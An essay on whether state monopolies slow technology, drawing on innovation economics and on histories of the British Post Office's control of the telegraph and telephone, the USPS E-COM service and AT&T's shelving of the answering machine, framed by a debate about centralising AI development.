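# State monopolies as a way to slow technology, and whether one could slow AI

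## What is a state monopoly, and why might it slow a technology?

A state monopoly is an activity that only the government, or a body it owns, may lawfully carry out. Postal services in many countries are still at least partly state monopolies, and telephone networks and railways often were until governments began to privatise them in recent decades. Critics usually complain that such monopolies are slow to adopt anything new, but some people now hope that one would slow AI for this reason. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, published by the research group Forethought in December 2024, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tentatively argued against merging US efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do). The researcher John Wentworth objected that a merger would "massively slow down capabilities progress", and Davidson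 took him to mean that this was a reason to merge, since delay would leave more time to make the technology safe.

A state monopoly differs from a regulated monopoly, which is a private company that the state supervises and protects from competitors. The standard example is the Bell System, the AT&T group that dominated American telephone service until its breakup in 1984. Consolidation means merging many projects or funding streams into one, with or without state ownership. A government can consolidate a field without forbidding anyone to enter it, by paying for one project where it used to pay for ten. If nobody else pays for the other nine, the result is much like a monopoly. Davidson and Hadshar use "centralising" for a merger of all existing projects or the closure of all but the leader. They exclude a system in which a regulator decides which of several developers may train a new model.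 A single government project, in which only one state-directed body may train a country's most advanced AI models, would combine consolidation with a legal ban on everyone else.

Governments have mostly set up monopolies for reasons such as revenue, security or uniform service, and any delay to the technology was a side effect. A monopoly can also be a deliberate brake, meaning that a government sets it up or keeps it to hold a technology back. Even then, the slowing may be untargeted, delaying useful work, including work on safety, as well as dangerous work.

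A monopoly can delay the invention of a technology, its deployment to the people who could use it, or the fall in price that determines how many of them can afford it. One of these can slow while another speeds up. In *The Progress Paradox*, Matt Prewitt, a former antitrust lawyer and a critic of the belief that competition breeds invention, writes that after Bell's early patents expired in 1894, American telephone prices fell and service spread while the technology stagnated. By his account, AT&T's later monopoly brought high prices and rapid technical work. This second pattern matters for using a monopoly to hold back a dangerous technology, because high prices can keep the public from using it while the monopolist's own laboratory continues to develop it quickly.

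### Why a monopolist has less reason to invent

The best-known reason to expect less invention from a monopoly is the replacement effect. A new product displaces profits that the monopolist already earns, so the monopolist gains less from it than a newcomer would. Suppose an invention would earn 100 a year and cost 50 a year to develop. A newcomer would come out 50 ahead. A monopolist that already earns 70 a year from an older product, which the new one would replace entirely, would earn only 30 more. That is less than the cost of development, so even a diligent, far-sighted monopolist would decline.

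The economist Kenneth Arrow put the argument in general form in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He compared a competitive industry with a monopolised one, where the same invention lowers the cost of making each unit from c to c′. In the competitive industry, many firms sell at cost, and an inventor charges them a royalty on every unit. The royalty cannot exceed c − c′, because the firms would otherwise go back to the old method. In the monopolised industry, only the monopolist can invent, and its reward is P′ − P, its profit after the invention minus its profit before.

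Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p, and an invention cuts the unit cost from 60 to 40. Competitive firms sell 40 units at a price of 60, so the inventor can collect a royalty of 20 on each and earn 800. A monopolist sells 20 units at a price of 80 before the invention, for a profit of 400, and 30 units at 70 afterwards, for a profit of 900, so it gains 500. If the invention instead cuts the cost to 10, the inventor's most profitable price is 55. That is below the old cost of 60, so the inventor takes the full monopoly profit of 2,025. The monopolist would earn the same 2,025 but already had 400, so it gains 1,625.

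As the invention gets larger, the gap between the two rewards grows, from 300 to 400 in this market, until it equals the monopolist's old profit. The ratio between them shrinks from 1.6 to about 1.25. Arrow proved that both patterns hold in general. So in proportional terms, a monopolist's motive falls furthest behind on small improvements.

Arrow's argument fits a state monopoly better than it fits most private firms in one respect. By monopoly he meant a barrier to entry, and he treated a firm that is only temporarily ahead because of an earlier invention as closer to the competitive case. A legal ban on competitors is as firm a barrier as there is. But Arrow's monopolist maximises profit, and a government department may not. The effect still persists to some degree, because the department or the treasury behind it loses the old income when the new service arrives, and the staff of the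 old service may lose their jobs. However, a minister can decide to introduce or block the new service even when the finances favour the opposite.

The result also depends on the kind of invention. Arrow analysed cheaper ways of making an existing product, while *Product Innovation Incentives* models new products that sell alongside the old one. In that model, the ranking reverses if the new product is better than the old one, and a monopolist that sells both has a stronger incentive to innovate than a firm competing against the old product's seller.

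### Protected revenue and closed entry

A monopoly can also hold back other people's inventions to protect its income from an older service. Its fees pay for its staff and buildings, and often for unprofitable routes that the government wants to keep open. A new service threatens to take its most profitable customers first. If the monopoly legally controls the new service too, its managers can price it high enough not to hurt the old one, or license it to others on terms that make up the lost income. Either choice delays deployment and keeps the price up, even while inventors in other countries continue their work.

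This protection does not last where outsiders are free to enter. The threat of entry can even push a monopolist to innovate more than a newcomer would. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982, and *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) contrasts it with Arrow's. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, and that if a rival obtained a certain invention, the two would share the market and earn 40 each. The rival would gain 40 from the invention, but the monopolist would lose 60 if the rival got it. The monopolist should therefore outbid the rival for the invention or develop it first.

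A ban on entry removes that motive, because no rival could use the invention, and leaves only the replacement effect. This is probably the most important difference between a legal monopoly and a dominant company, so evidence about how large private firms approach research is a poor guide to state bodies.

The ban also makes the monopoly itself run less well. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a "folk wisdom" among economists that competition makes firms run better. Similarly, the economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." In one formal version of the idea, owners cannot fully observe how hard managers work, but managers work harder when they fear bankruptcy, and competition makes bankruptcy more likely. A state body that cannot go bankrupt lacks that pressure, though its ministers may apply others.

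### One design, or several

A monopoly has one management, which will probably choose one design, and this can reduce the chance of success. Suppose five teams work on a technical problem using different methods, each with a 20% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so at least one succeeds 67% of the time, compared with 20% for a single team. But if all five teams share a mistaken assumption, they will fail together, and the money spent on the extra teams will have achieved very little.

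Parallel paths are several independent attempts at the same technical problem, run at the same time. The idea comes largely from economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force in the 1950s. They complained that the Air Force ran its research too centrally and worried too much about duplication. Nelson (1959) concluded in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that parallel paths are most worthwhile when the advance sought is large, when nobody knows which approach will work, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

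*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) retells a later example by Richard Nelson about developing a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build. Testing then shows whether the design is good, which has a 40% probability, or poor. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds one prototype and finishes it, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. If it builds two at the same time and finishes the better one, the expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months, because the second prototype cuts the chance of having only a poor design to finish from 60% to 36%.

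Scherer points out that Nelson left out a third option, trying designs one at a time until one is good. With at most three tries, this costs $80.4 million on average, less than any parallel strategy, but takes 65.7 months. A public official whose job is to avoid duplication could easily choose this option. It would save the public about $8 million, but the aircraft would arrive about fifteen months later than with two prototypes at once.

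The argument also applies when the competing teams have the same owner. The American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War was a single state project, and Scherer reports that officials at first backed five methods of producing the explosive material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and carried four of them into production. The ranking of the methods by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge, one of the two favourites in December 1941, proved intractable, and its production plant lost its authorisation in November 1942.

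A single owner may even run parallel paths better than a market does. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, found that the bomb project's managers combined methods and added new ones along the way, rather than only picking a winner from a fixed list. Rival companies would struggle to do that, since each guards its results. Arrow had already argued that a new line of research should begin with a wide variety of studies, with the less promising ones dropped as results come in. Each such decision should draw on everything that all the teams have learned, and Arrow thought a fully decentralised market was incompatible with sharing information that freely.

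A monopoly that funds parallel paths need not be slow, but nothing outside it compels it to keep paying for the second path, and the temptation to stop grows with the cost. Charles Hitch of RAND gave an example in a comment printed with Arrow's paper. Before the war, the US Army Air Corps would announce a competition for a new aircraft, companies would build prototypes with their own money, and the Air Corps would fly them and buy the best. By the early 1960s, the Air Force usually chose a winner from drawings, because developing one new vehicle now cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion. Companies made optimistic promises at the drawing stage, the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic, and some of the resulting specifications were unrealistic enough to cause what Hitch called "inordinate delay". The winning company then worked under close official supervision but faced no further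 competition.

In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey sees the same weakness in whole economies. State planning in postwar France and state-owned firms in Italy, he argues, did well at predictable catch-up and poorly once progress depended on exploring unfamiliar ground. This is compatible with Arrow's result that a monopolist's motive to innovate lags furthest behind on small improvements, because Arrow's model assumes everyone already knows what the invention is and what it would save, and only has to decide whether to pay for it. Frey is concerned with finding the invention, where the number of independent searchers matters more than the size of each one's reward.

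### Yearly budgets

Many public bodies depend on money that a legislature votes each year, and this can delay a long project even when nobody wants to stop it. Part of any budget goes to upkeep, such as salaries, buildings and maintenance. Suppose a project needs five years at 100 a year, of which 30 is upkeep and 70 pays for progress. If a government short of money cuts the grant to 60, upkeep still takes 30, which leaves only 30 for progress. The project then takes almost twelve years instead of five and costs 700 in total instead of 500. It will look slow and extravagant to anyone who reads the accounts later.

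Public money can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping bad projects alive. Qian and Xu, in *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies*, argue that because nobody can tell early on which innovations will succeed, progress depends on stopping the failures. A central funder finds that hard because, by the time a project looks poor, the early money is already spent and finishing may seem cheaper than starting again. The project's managers know this. Officials who foresee the problem screen projects strictly before they begin, using existing information. This weeds out some bad projects, but it also rejects promising ones and delays the rest.

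### Schumpeter and the inverted U

The economist Joseph Schumpeter, by contrast, argued in 1943 that competition can weaken the incentive to innovate. An inventor recovers the cost of research only by earning more than rivals do for a while. If rivals copy the invention at once, the price drops to the cost of production and the inventor loses money. Patents grant a temporary monopoly for this reason. Schumpeter added that firms under heavy competition have less money to spend on research, and John Kenneth Galbraith argued much the same in the 1950s. On this view, large and secure firms are best placed to do expensive research, and Prewitt cites Bell Labs, which AT&T founded in 1925, as proof.

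Schumpeter's argument applies less well to a legal monopoly, because it concerns a monopoly that a firm wins by inventing something and will lose when someone else invents something better. A body with a permanent legal monopoly keeps it whether or not it invents anything. It does have money for research, though, and a government that wants research can order it to spend that money.

Theory and evidence on competition and innovation long disagreed, until Aghion, Bloom and colleagues proposed in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) that competition can either encourage or discourage innovation, depending on how strong the competition is. They studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in seventeen industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition as one minus the average profit margin in each industry, so 1 means perfect competition and lower scores mean more market power.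 They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95, close to the middle of their sample, and then fell, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

Their explanation depends on how far apart the firms in an industry are technologically. When two firms are level, more competition reduces the profit each makes by standing still, so each has more to gain by pulling ahead. When one firm is well behind, its profit is already small, so more competition mostly reduces what it could earn by catching up, and it gives up trying. Most industries contain level firms when competition is low, so extra competition speeds up innovation. When competition is already high, extra competition slows innovation because most industries consist of a leader and a discouraged follower.

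Innovation could also affect competition, since a firm that innovates may drive out its rivals. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in competition that came from politics and had little to do with any industry's inventiveness: the privatisations of Margaret Thatcher's government, the European single market, and orders from the British competition authority. They still found an upside-down U. Later results have been mixed. Griffith and Van Reenen, one of whom co-wrote the 2005 paper, cite a study of American data that found innovation fell as competition rose, and a Spanish study that found innovation increased. They judge that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well" and that the relation is on average more positive than negative.

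These data don't show where a state monopoly would fall on this curve. It may well belong at the far left, where any opening of the market would speed up innovation, but the curve begins at a score of about 0.87, a profit margin of 13%, and every firm in the sample was a listed company with shareholders. The score would also be misleading for a state monopoly, because a state post office that sets its prices to cover its costs earns no margin and would score as perfectly competitive.

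### Measuring the delay

Nobody can observe the technology that would have existed without the monopoly, so every estimate of delay needs a comparison. The simplest is with another country that left the same technology to private firms. This works best for deployment and price, which can be measured by subscribers per head and tariffs. It works less well for invention, because an invention made in one country soon spreads to others. Countries also differ in wealth, geography and experience of war, any of which may explain a gap between them.

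Another approach is to compare the same country before and after the monopoly ends. This holds geography constant, but technology would have advanced even if the monopoly had stayed. Suppose patents in the field rise from 100 a year to 130 after the monopoly ends, while patents in similar fields that never had a monopoly rise from 100 to 120 over the same years. The end of the monopoly can then plausibly account for only 10 of the extra 30.

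A natural experiment improves on both. An event outside the researchers' control, and unrelated to the technology's prospects, changes the rules for some inventors but not others. In 1956 a legal settlement obliged AT&T to license all its existing patents for free, and *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measures the invention that followed by counting later patents that cited AT&T's. Such events are rare. Griffith and Van Reenen call the evidence from changes in competition policy "thin", and it is mixed. They contrast gains in innovation after the AT&T breakup with a study of American cartels that found more innovation while the cartels were operating than after prosecutors broke them up, which its author attributes to the extra money cartels had for research. *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (ProMarket,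 2023), by the economists who analysed the breakup, says there is little evidence either way on breaking up dominant companies.

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of comparison. Research spending measures effort, not results, so a wasteful monopoly can score well on it. Patents measure results, but their value can range from nothing to billions, and a state body working in secret may file none. Productivity, the output a firm gets from given inputs, mostly reflects the adoption of other people's inventions, so it is a better guide to deployment than to invention.

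States often take over technologies that are already very expensive or dangerous, and these would advance slowly whoever controlled them. The main risk in a simple comparison is therefore mistaking the effects of that difficulty for the effects of the monopoly. With Hitch's aircraft, for example, rising development costs led the Air Force to back one design, but those costs would have stretched out development under any policy. The opposite error is also possible. When a government takes over a field that nobody had funded before, the new money speeds up progress, and people may wrongly attribute the gain to the monopoly.

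One partial check on whether a monopoly slowed a technology is to compare dates. If progress had already slowed before the state took over, the monopoly did not start the slowdown, though it may have prolonged it. Another is to look at whether the rules changed when progress resumed, or whether a new material or instrument had become available. Readers of Davidson and Hadshar's post disagreed about this kind of question in the case of nuclear fusion. One held that the field centralised because fusion was hard, and another that centralised funding had shut out better designs. Dates and patent counts can do little to settle such a dispute, because the designs that nobody had the money to try left no record.

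## How did postal monopolies treat the telegraph, the telephone and electronic mail?

Governments already held monopolies over carrying letters when the telegraph, the telephone and electronic mail each came to threaten the income from them. The British Post Office took control of the telegraph and later the telephone. The US Congress left both to private companies, apart from two short experiments. Comparing the two countries gives a rough idea of how far a postal monopoly slowed competing technologies.

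### The letter monopoly

In the United States, the postal monopoly rests on the Private Express Statutes, which give the United States Postal Service (USPS) the exclusive right, with some exceptions, to carry letters for payment. Anyone else who sets up a regular letter service commits a crime. According to USPS's *608 Quick Service Guide*, the statutes are meant to stop couriers from competing only on the most profitable routes, so that USPS can serve the whole country at uniform rates.

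The US inherited its postal monopoly from the colonial post. The British Crown had wanted a profit from it, according to a USPS text in Postal Employee Network's *Can I Start My Own Postal Delivery Service?* (2024), while the founders of the US wanted it to raise money to expand the mail. Douglas Adie, a critic of the American statutes, writes that the Stuart kings of England instead used the monopoly mostly to find treason by opening letters, which was cheaper when they had fewer carriers to watch.

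A uniform price makes a post office vulnerable to new competitors. Suppose a town letter costs 1 to deliver and a country letter costs 5, and the post office charges 2 for either. With 75 town letters and 25 country letters, it takes in 200 and spends 200. If a new service wins 40 of the town letters, the post office takes in 120 from the remaining 60 letters and spends 160. To break even, it must raise its price to about 2.67, which will drive more customers to the new service. A ban on rival letter carriers does not help if the rival sends messages by wire, so the post office has a strong motive to extend its monopoly to messages sent that way.

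### How Britain nationalised the telegraph

Private companies built Britain's telegraph network. Under an Act of 1869, the Post Office bought them out and took over the inland network on 5 February 1870. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) quotes the writer John Harper, who said the network was nationalised because officials feared that private telegrams would damage postal revenue and because businesses were unhappy with the competing companies' service.

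Laws Webb, a telephone specialist and opponent of state control who wrote around 1910, put the purchase price at £10.8 million and the losses over the next forty years at more than £35 million. The Post Office therefore already had a costly and unprofitable network to protect when the telephone reached Britain in 1877.

Two private companies, one using Alexander Graham Bell's patents and the other Thomas Edison's, opened telephone exchanges in London in 1879. The Post Office sued. The 1869 Act gave it a monopoly on sending telegrams, defined as messages sent by telegraph, and defined a telegraph as any apparatus that transmitted messages "by means of electric signals". In *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London*, the company argued that Parliament could not have meant to cover a process that nobody knew of in 1869. The court rejected this argument on 20 December 1880, holding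 that the telephone was a telegraph even though it "was not invented or contemplated in 1869" (quoted in Purple Motes, *classifying communications services*, 2011). Telephone conversations therefore counted as telegrams, and British law did not distinguish the two until 1951.

In the Act, Parliament had described the telegraph by its function, so the monopoly also covered later inventions that did the same thing by other means, including the telephone. A monopoly over carrying paper letters would not have covered the telephone.

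### Licences, trunk lines and the takeover of 1912

The ruling did not give the Post Office control of the telephone, because the companies still held the patents. The Bell and Edison companies had merged to form the United Telephone Company, and as a compromise the Post Office granted it a 31-year operating licence on 1 January 1881, according to BT Archives' *Private and municipal telephone companies* (2008).

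*Troublesome telephony* (Kay, 2015) describes the Post Office's terms for telephone companies. Each company paid the Post Office 10% of its gross receipts, could serve only a few miles around the centre of a town, and could not open call offices where non-subscribers could pay to make a call. The Post Office would build the trunk lines between towns and rent them to the companies.

Each of these terms protected the telegraph. Under the distance limit, a telephone could replace a messenger within a town, but it could replace a telegram to another town only if the Post Office built the line and collected the rent. Without call offices, anyone who could not afford a yearly subscription still had to send a telegram. The Post Office charged the royalty on receipts, not profits, so it was hardest on services with thin margins. A company with receipts of £100 and costs of £85 would keep £5 instead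 of £15.

In 1884, under pressure from Parliament, the press and the companies, Postmaster General Henry Fawcett dropped the distance limit and allowed the companies to build trunk lines and open call offices, though he kept the royalty. The trunk network then grew quickly in the north of England, and London joined it in July 1890. Because the same companies built the lines soon after the rules changed, this is good evidence that the licence terms had delayed deployment, though the delay it shows is less than four years.

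The companies restricted the telephone too. The United Telephone Company sued anyone who used a telephone outside its patents and bought up its rivals. One rival, the London and Globe, charged £10 a year, half of United's price, until United acquired it in 1884. In 1889 the National Telephone Company, which had started as a subsidiary, absorbed United. When the patents were about to expire and new competitors appeared, National cut its prices outside London twice in less than a year but kept charging £20 in London. By 1894 it was the only private telephone company left.

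The Post Office could have competed with these companies, but it made little progress. In March 1892 it had 35 exchanges with 4,691 lines, while National already had 23,585 lines at the 1889 merger. According to BT Archives, the Post Office could not compete effectively until the companies' patents expired.

In 1892 two telephone companies asked Parliament for the power to dig up streets and lay their wires underground. The Post Office opposed them and offered to buy the trunk lines instead, so that rival local companies could connect through one national network. It completed the purchase in February 1897. The plan was meant to encourage competition, but the most serious new rival had already merged with the National Telephone Company in 1893.

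In 1899 Parliament then allowed towns to run telephone services, but of 1,334 eligible bodies only 13 applied for licences and six opened a service. Most of them underestimated their costs, charged too little to cover them and bought outdated equipment. Glasgow sold its system to the Post Office in 1906 for £305,000. Only Hull kept its service for long, until 2007.

An agreement that took effect in 1905 began to unify the National Telephone Company's system with the Post Office's. By then, everyone knew that National's licence would end on 31 December 1911. A company whose licence is due to end has little reason to lay cables that will take twenty years to pay for themselves, unless it can count on a fair price for them, so the approaching takeover may have discouraged investment. The Post Office took over National's network when the licence ended, and in 1912 it became the only supplier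 of telephone service in the country, except in Hull, Portsmouth and Guernsey.

### Was the Post Office to blame?

By the 1920s, Britain had far fewer telephones per head than several other countries. The Postmaster General told Parliament in July 1926 that Britain had 3.28 telephones for every 100 people (Hansard, 1926). At the start of 1925, the US had 14.2, Canada 11.6, Sweden 6.9 and Germany 3.9. The British figure is probably more recent than the others, so the real gap may have been slightly larger.

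By the time of these figures, the state had run the country's telephones for fourteen years, four of them during a world war. The figures cannot separate the effect of the old licences from the effects of public ownership, the war or lower incomes. Public ownership cannot explain the whole gap, because by then Sweden and nearly every other country except the US had put their telephones under government control.

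The American economist Hugo Meyer made the best-known early attack on the Post Office in *The British State Telegraphs* (1907) and a companion volume, *Public Ownership and the Telephone in Great Britain*. The first book examined the problem of a large body of civil servants in a democracy. According to a review in The Spectator (1908), Meyer showed that postal workers organised to pressure members of Parliament, who repeatedly gave in. Lewin Hill, a witness to an official inquiry, complained that the Post Office employed its staff permanently "whether they are efficient or not". If Meyer was right, politics made the telegraph expensive to run, and its losses then gave the Post Office more reason to hold back the telephone.

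In a 1977 essay on what he called the "years of delay", the historian Charles Perry blamed the Post Office and the Treasury for holding back the telephone before 1912. He argued that officials saw it as a luxury, licensed several companies in the hope of competition, which proved wasteful, and worried too much about protecting the telegraph's income. Most later writers have accepted his argument.

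Kay disputes that there was any delay, at least up to the early 1890s. In his view, Perry assumed that the telephone was already easy to use and obviously useful, and that anyone who could get one would want it. Kay's sources describe subscribers who had trouble reaching the exchange and overheard other people's conversations. One solicitor in Leeds gave up his telephone because he could visit most of the people he wanted to speak to faster than he could call them. A subscription outside London usually cost between £15 and £20 a year, while the youngest telegraph boys earned 7 shillings a week, or about £18 a year, and could carry parcels as well as messages. The post was also frequent. In 1882 one columnist complained that letters already arrived at her door every two hours.

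Kay makes a good case that many people had sensible reasons not to want a telephone in the 1880s. But early telephones had faults in America too, so those faults do not explain why Britain was so far behind by 1925. The price was high partly because the regional companies paid a royalty to the Post Office and a further charge to United for its instruments.

Competition is probably a better explanation for the American lead. Holcombe (1911) wrote that open competition in the US began when the main telephone patents expired in 1893, and that the Bell companies and independent ones competed intensely until the economic crisis of 1907. In Britain, the patents expired a few years earlier, but a new company still needed a licence from the Post Office, and the National Telephone Company soon absorbed its main rivals.

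Foreman-Peck's *Competition, Ownership and Productivity Growth* examines the British reforms of the 1980s, when the government allowed some competition in telecommunications and sold a large stake in British Telecom, the Post Office's successor in telephones. He estimated what efficiency growth would have been without the reforms and found that they had changed it very little. This is not direct evidence about 1912, but it is another reason to doubt that public ownership was the main cause of Britain's low numbers.

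### The American contrast

The US government owned a telegraph line before the British government did. In 1843 Congress gave the inventor Samuel Morse $30,000 to build a line from Washington to Baltimore, and he sent a message along it in May 1844. The Post Office Department ran the line from 1845. Postmaster General Cave Johnson told Congress in 1846 that it was unsafe to leave so powerful an instrument in private hands without legal control. Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office* recounts that Congress still refused to pay for an extension, and that the department leased the line to a private operator in 1847.

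Others besides Johnson wanted public ownership. The politician Henry Clay warned in 1844 that private owners could use the telegraph to "monopolize intelligence", by which he meant news. In 1871 President Ulysses Grant supported merging the telegraph with the post, partly because a public network could reach areas where no private company would build. Janson and Yoo count more than two dozen proposals to nationalise the telegraph between 1871 and 1884. Committees approved about three quarters of them, but Congress passed none.

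Supporters of the American proposals mostly expected government ownership to lower prices and extend service, which would spread the technology rather than slow it. Congress's refusal did not produce lasting competition. By 1866 one private company, Western Union, had bought its last two national competitors. The comparison with Britain is therefore largely between a state monopoly and private ones, except for the years of open telephone competition after 1893.

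The US tried state control of the telephone once, during the First World War. Albert Burleson, who became Postmaster General in 1913, had argued for public ownership of the telegraph and telephone lines since his first year in office. In June 1918 he told Congress that the government needed control to keep spies off the lines and that a large part of the system might stop working. The House approved a temporary takeover by 222 votes to 4, and President Woodrow Wilson put both systems under Burleson's control from 31 July 1918.

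The Post Office Department had almost nobody who could run a telephone network, so Burleson ordered the companies' managers to carry on as before and came to rely on advice from AT&T's president, Theodore Vail. Long-distance rates rose by about 20% in January 1919, the public turned against the arrangement, and the government returned the wires at the end of July 1919. According to a document in the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, the Bell System's physical property was worth about $1.2 billion, and the public's main objection to keeping it was the cost of buying it.

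A single year under the same managers can't show whether state ownership would have slowed the technology. Janson and Yoo argue, however, that Burleson's policy of merging rival telephone companies during the takeover helped AT&T regain its monopoly. Historians had usually attributed AT&T's return to monopoly to the economics of telephone networks or to weak enforcement of competition law. If Janson and Yoo are right, a brief state monopoly strengthened a private monopoly that lasted for decades.

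### E-COM, the Postal Service's electronic mail

By the 1970s, the threat to the mail came from computers. About 70% of first-class mail was transactions such as bills, orders and payments. *United States Postal Service*, a 1978 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, cited estimates that electronic systems might eventually take 20% to 50% of all first-class mail. The Postal Service, which had replaced the Post Office Department after a 1970 reform, decided to offer its own electronic service.

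The US Postal Service called its electronic mail service E-COM, short for Electronic Computer Originated Mail. The main study of it is *The Premature Death of Electronic Mail* (Ellis 2013). Under the plan that the Postal Service submitted in September 1978, a business would send messages from its own computer to a central postal computer in Virginia. The Postal Service would pass each message over a leased network to whichever of 25 post offices was nearest the recipient. Staff there would print it, put it in an envelope and add it to the ordinary mail, for delivery within two days.

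Telecommunications companies objected strongly, arguing that the Postal Service would use profits from its letter monopoly to sell E-COM below cost and would later claim a monopoly on messages sent between computers. Large mailers feared paying for the new service through higher postage. One competitor, Graphnet, complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telecommunications. The FCC ruled in 1979 that it would regulate all of E-COM, including delivery of the printed letters, if the service went ahead.

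The Postal Rate Commission, which reviewed postal prices and services, wanted to avoid a conflict with the FCC. After fifteen months, it approved a different design in December 1979. The Postal Service could print and deliver messages but could not transmit them, so each customer had to sign a separate contract with a telecommunications company. The Commission also barred the Postal Service from using income from ordinary mail to support E-COM. The Commission's chairman, James Duffy, dissented and called what remained "an envelope-stuffing service".

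E-COM opened on 4 January 1982, more than three years after it was first proposed. A message cost 26 cents for one page and 5 cents for a second, and customers had to send at least 200 at a time. USPS's *E-COM, Electronic Computer Originated Mail* reports 3.2 million messages in the first year, 15.3 million in fiscal year 1983 and 23 million in 1984. Most came from a few bulk senders. According to Buttondown's *E-COM*, a Washington Post investigation found that one direct-mail advertiser had sent between half and three quarters of the second year's messages.

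Buttondown, a newsletter company, reports that the Postal Service lost $5.25 on each letter in the first year, $1.24 in the second, and more than $40 million in all. *E-COM* (2023), an article in the letter carriers' union magazine, the Postal Record, traces the $5.25 figure to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. The figures are at least consistent with one another, because losses at those rates on 3.2 million letters in the first year and 15.3 million in the second come to about $36 million before the third year.

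In 1984 the Commission recommended doubling the price of a one-page message to 52 cents, then proposed 49 cents after the Postal Service objected. The Postal Service's governors thought either price would drive customers away. They tried to sell E-COM, found no buyer, and closed it in September 1985.

E-COM doesn't seem to have delayed anyone else's electronic mail; the delay mostly affected the Postal Service's own product. Researchers on the ARPANET, the military-funded forerunner of the internet, had been exchanging messages since the early 1970s, and the FCC had just opened public messaging services to competition. Ellis blames telecommunications companies and compliant regulators for E-COM's failure, but he concedes that it is hard to see how e-mail suffered without the Postal Service. E-COM's low price also didn't shut out the companies that had opposed it. In 1984, 528 of its 1,046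 certified customers were communications carriers, which could use it to deliver messages on paper.

The outcome might have been different if American regulators had treated a computer message as a letter, as the British court had treated a telephone call as a telegram. The Postal Service told the Commission that it did not intend to extend its monopoly to electronic transmission. But it did want the sole right to deliver printed copies of the messages, and the FCC's ruling prevented this.

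### Did the monopolies mean to slow the technology?

US postal officials were open about wanting to protect revenue. Around 1980, a senior postal official, Paul Jacquish, told a conference on electronic mail that "we must control service" and that the Postal Service had "a financial requirement" to do so, according to FedSmith (2002), a news site for US government employees. In the 1990s, GAO's *Postal Service Reform* found that the Postal Service still considered its letter monopoly necessary to protect mail volume and revenue.

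The evidence that anyone wanted to slow the technology for its own sake is much weaker. After the 1880 ruling, the British Post Office could have refused to license any telephone company. Instead, it issued a 31-year licence twelve days later and took a share of the receipts. Its limits on distance and on call offices did hold the telephone back, and officials must have known they would, but the purpose was to keep customers paying for telegrams. This kind of restraint depends on which service earns the owner more money, not on whether the new one is harmful.

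The Post Office's behaviour after the takeover also fits this explanation. In August 1912, seven months after it acquired National's network, the Postmaster General announced that long-distance calls at quieter times of day would cost between a quarter and three quarters less. Cheaper calls were a sensible way to earn money from lines that would otherwise have been idle, and an owner that wanted fewer calls would not have offered them.

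## Did the Bell System's monopoly slow American telecommunications?

While Britain was bringing its telephones under the Post Office, a private company, AT&T, was gaining a similar position in the United States. According to Prewitt, AT&T used the financial crisis of 1907, and money from the banker J. P. Morgan, to buy many small telephone companies. When the US Attorney General threatened to sue, AT&T responded in 1913 with the Kingsbury Commitment, a promise to let smaller companies pay to use its long-distance lines. Prewitt argues that this gave AT&T something close to legal approval of its monopoly.

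From 1934 the FCC supervised AT&T's long-distance business, while the states regulated local service. Under rate-of-return regulation, AT&T could charge enough to cover its costs and earn a permitted percentage on its invested capital. Watzinger and colleagues report that by 1956 the Bell System controlled 98% of long-distance facilities and 85% of local ones. Its local companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturer, Western Electric. Western Electric used designs from Bell Labs and made more than 90% of the country's telecommunications equipment.

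Two legal settlements, in 1956 and 1982, changed the terms of the Bell System's monopoly. Economists have treated both as natural experiments, so the monopoly's effects are unusually well measured. The evidence on individual delayed products is weaker, but it shows more clearly who caused each delay.

### The answering machine

In 1900 the Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen exhibited a machine that recorded sound magnetically on a wire and could take telephone messages. The engineer Clarence Hickman worked on this machine when he joined Bell Labs. Brady's *Clarence Hickman #2* (1999) reprints a letter in which Hickman recalled that the wire had to run at about six feet a second to make very useful recordings. He replaced it with thin tape and got much better recordings at about nine inches a second, an eighth of the speed.

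For six months in 1934, callers to Bell Labs heard a recorded greeting and could leave a message, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*. AT&T did not sell the machine. The law professor Tim Wu writes in *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* that the company ordered Bell Labs to stop all research on magnetic storage and concealed Hickman's work, which came to light only when the historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the Bell archives. The order may have been less absolute than Wu describes, because according to *AT&T's Response*, an online history of the machine, Bell Labs eventually found a small market for its tape recorders but let the technology languish.

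AT&T's managers feared that people would talk less freely if someone might be recording them. An executive wrote in 1930 that the recording device would "greatly restrict the use of the telephone". Businessmen, for example, might worry that a recorded conversation could undo a written contract. A company that had tried to sell Poulsen's machine claimed that AT&T expected to lose up to a third of its business.

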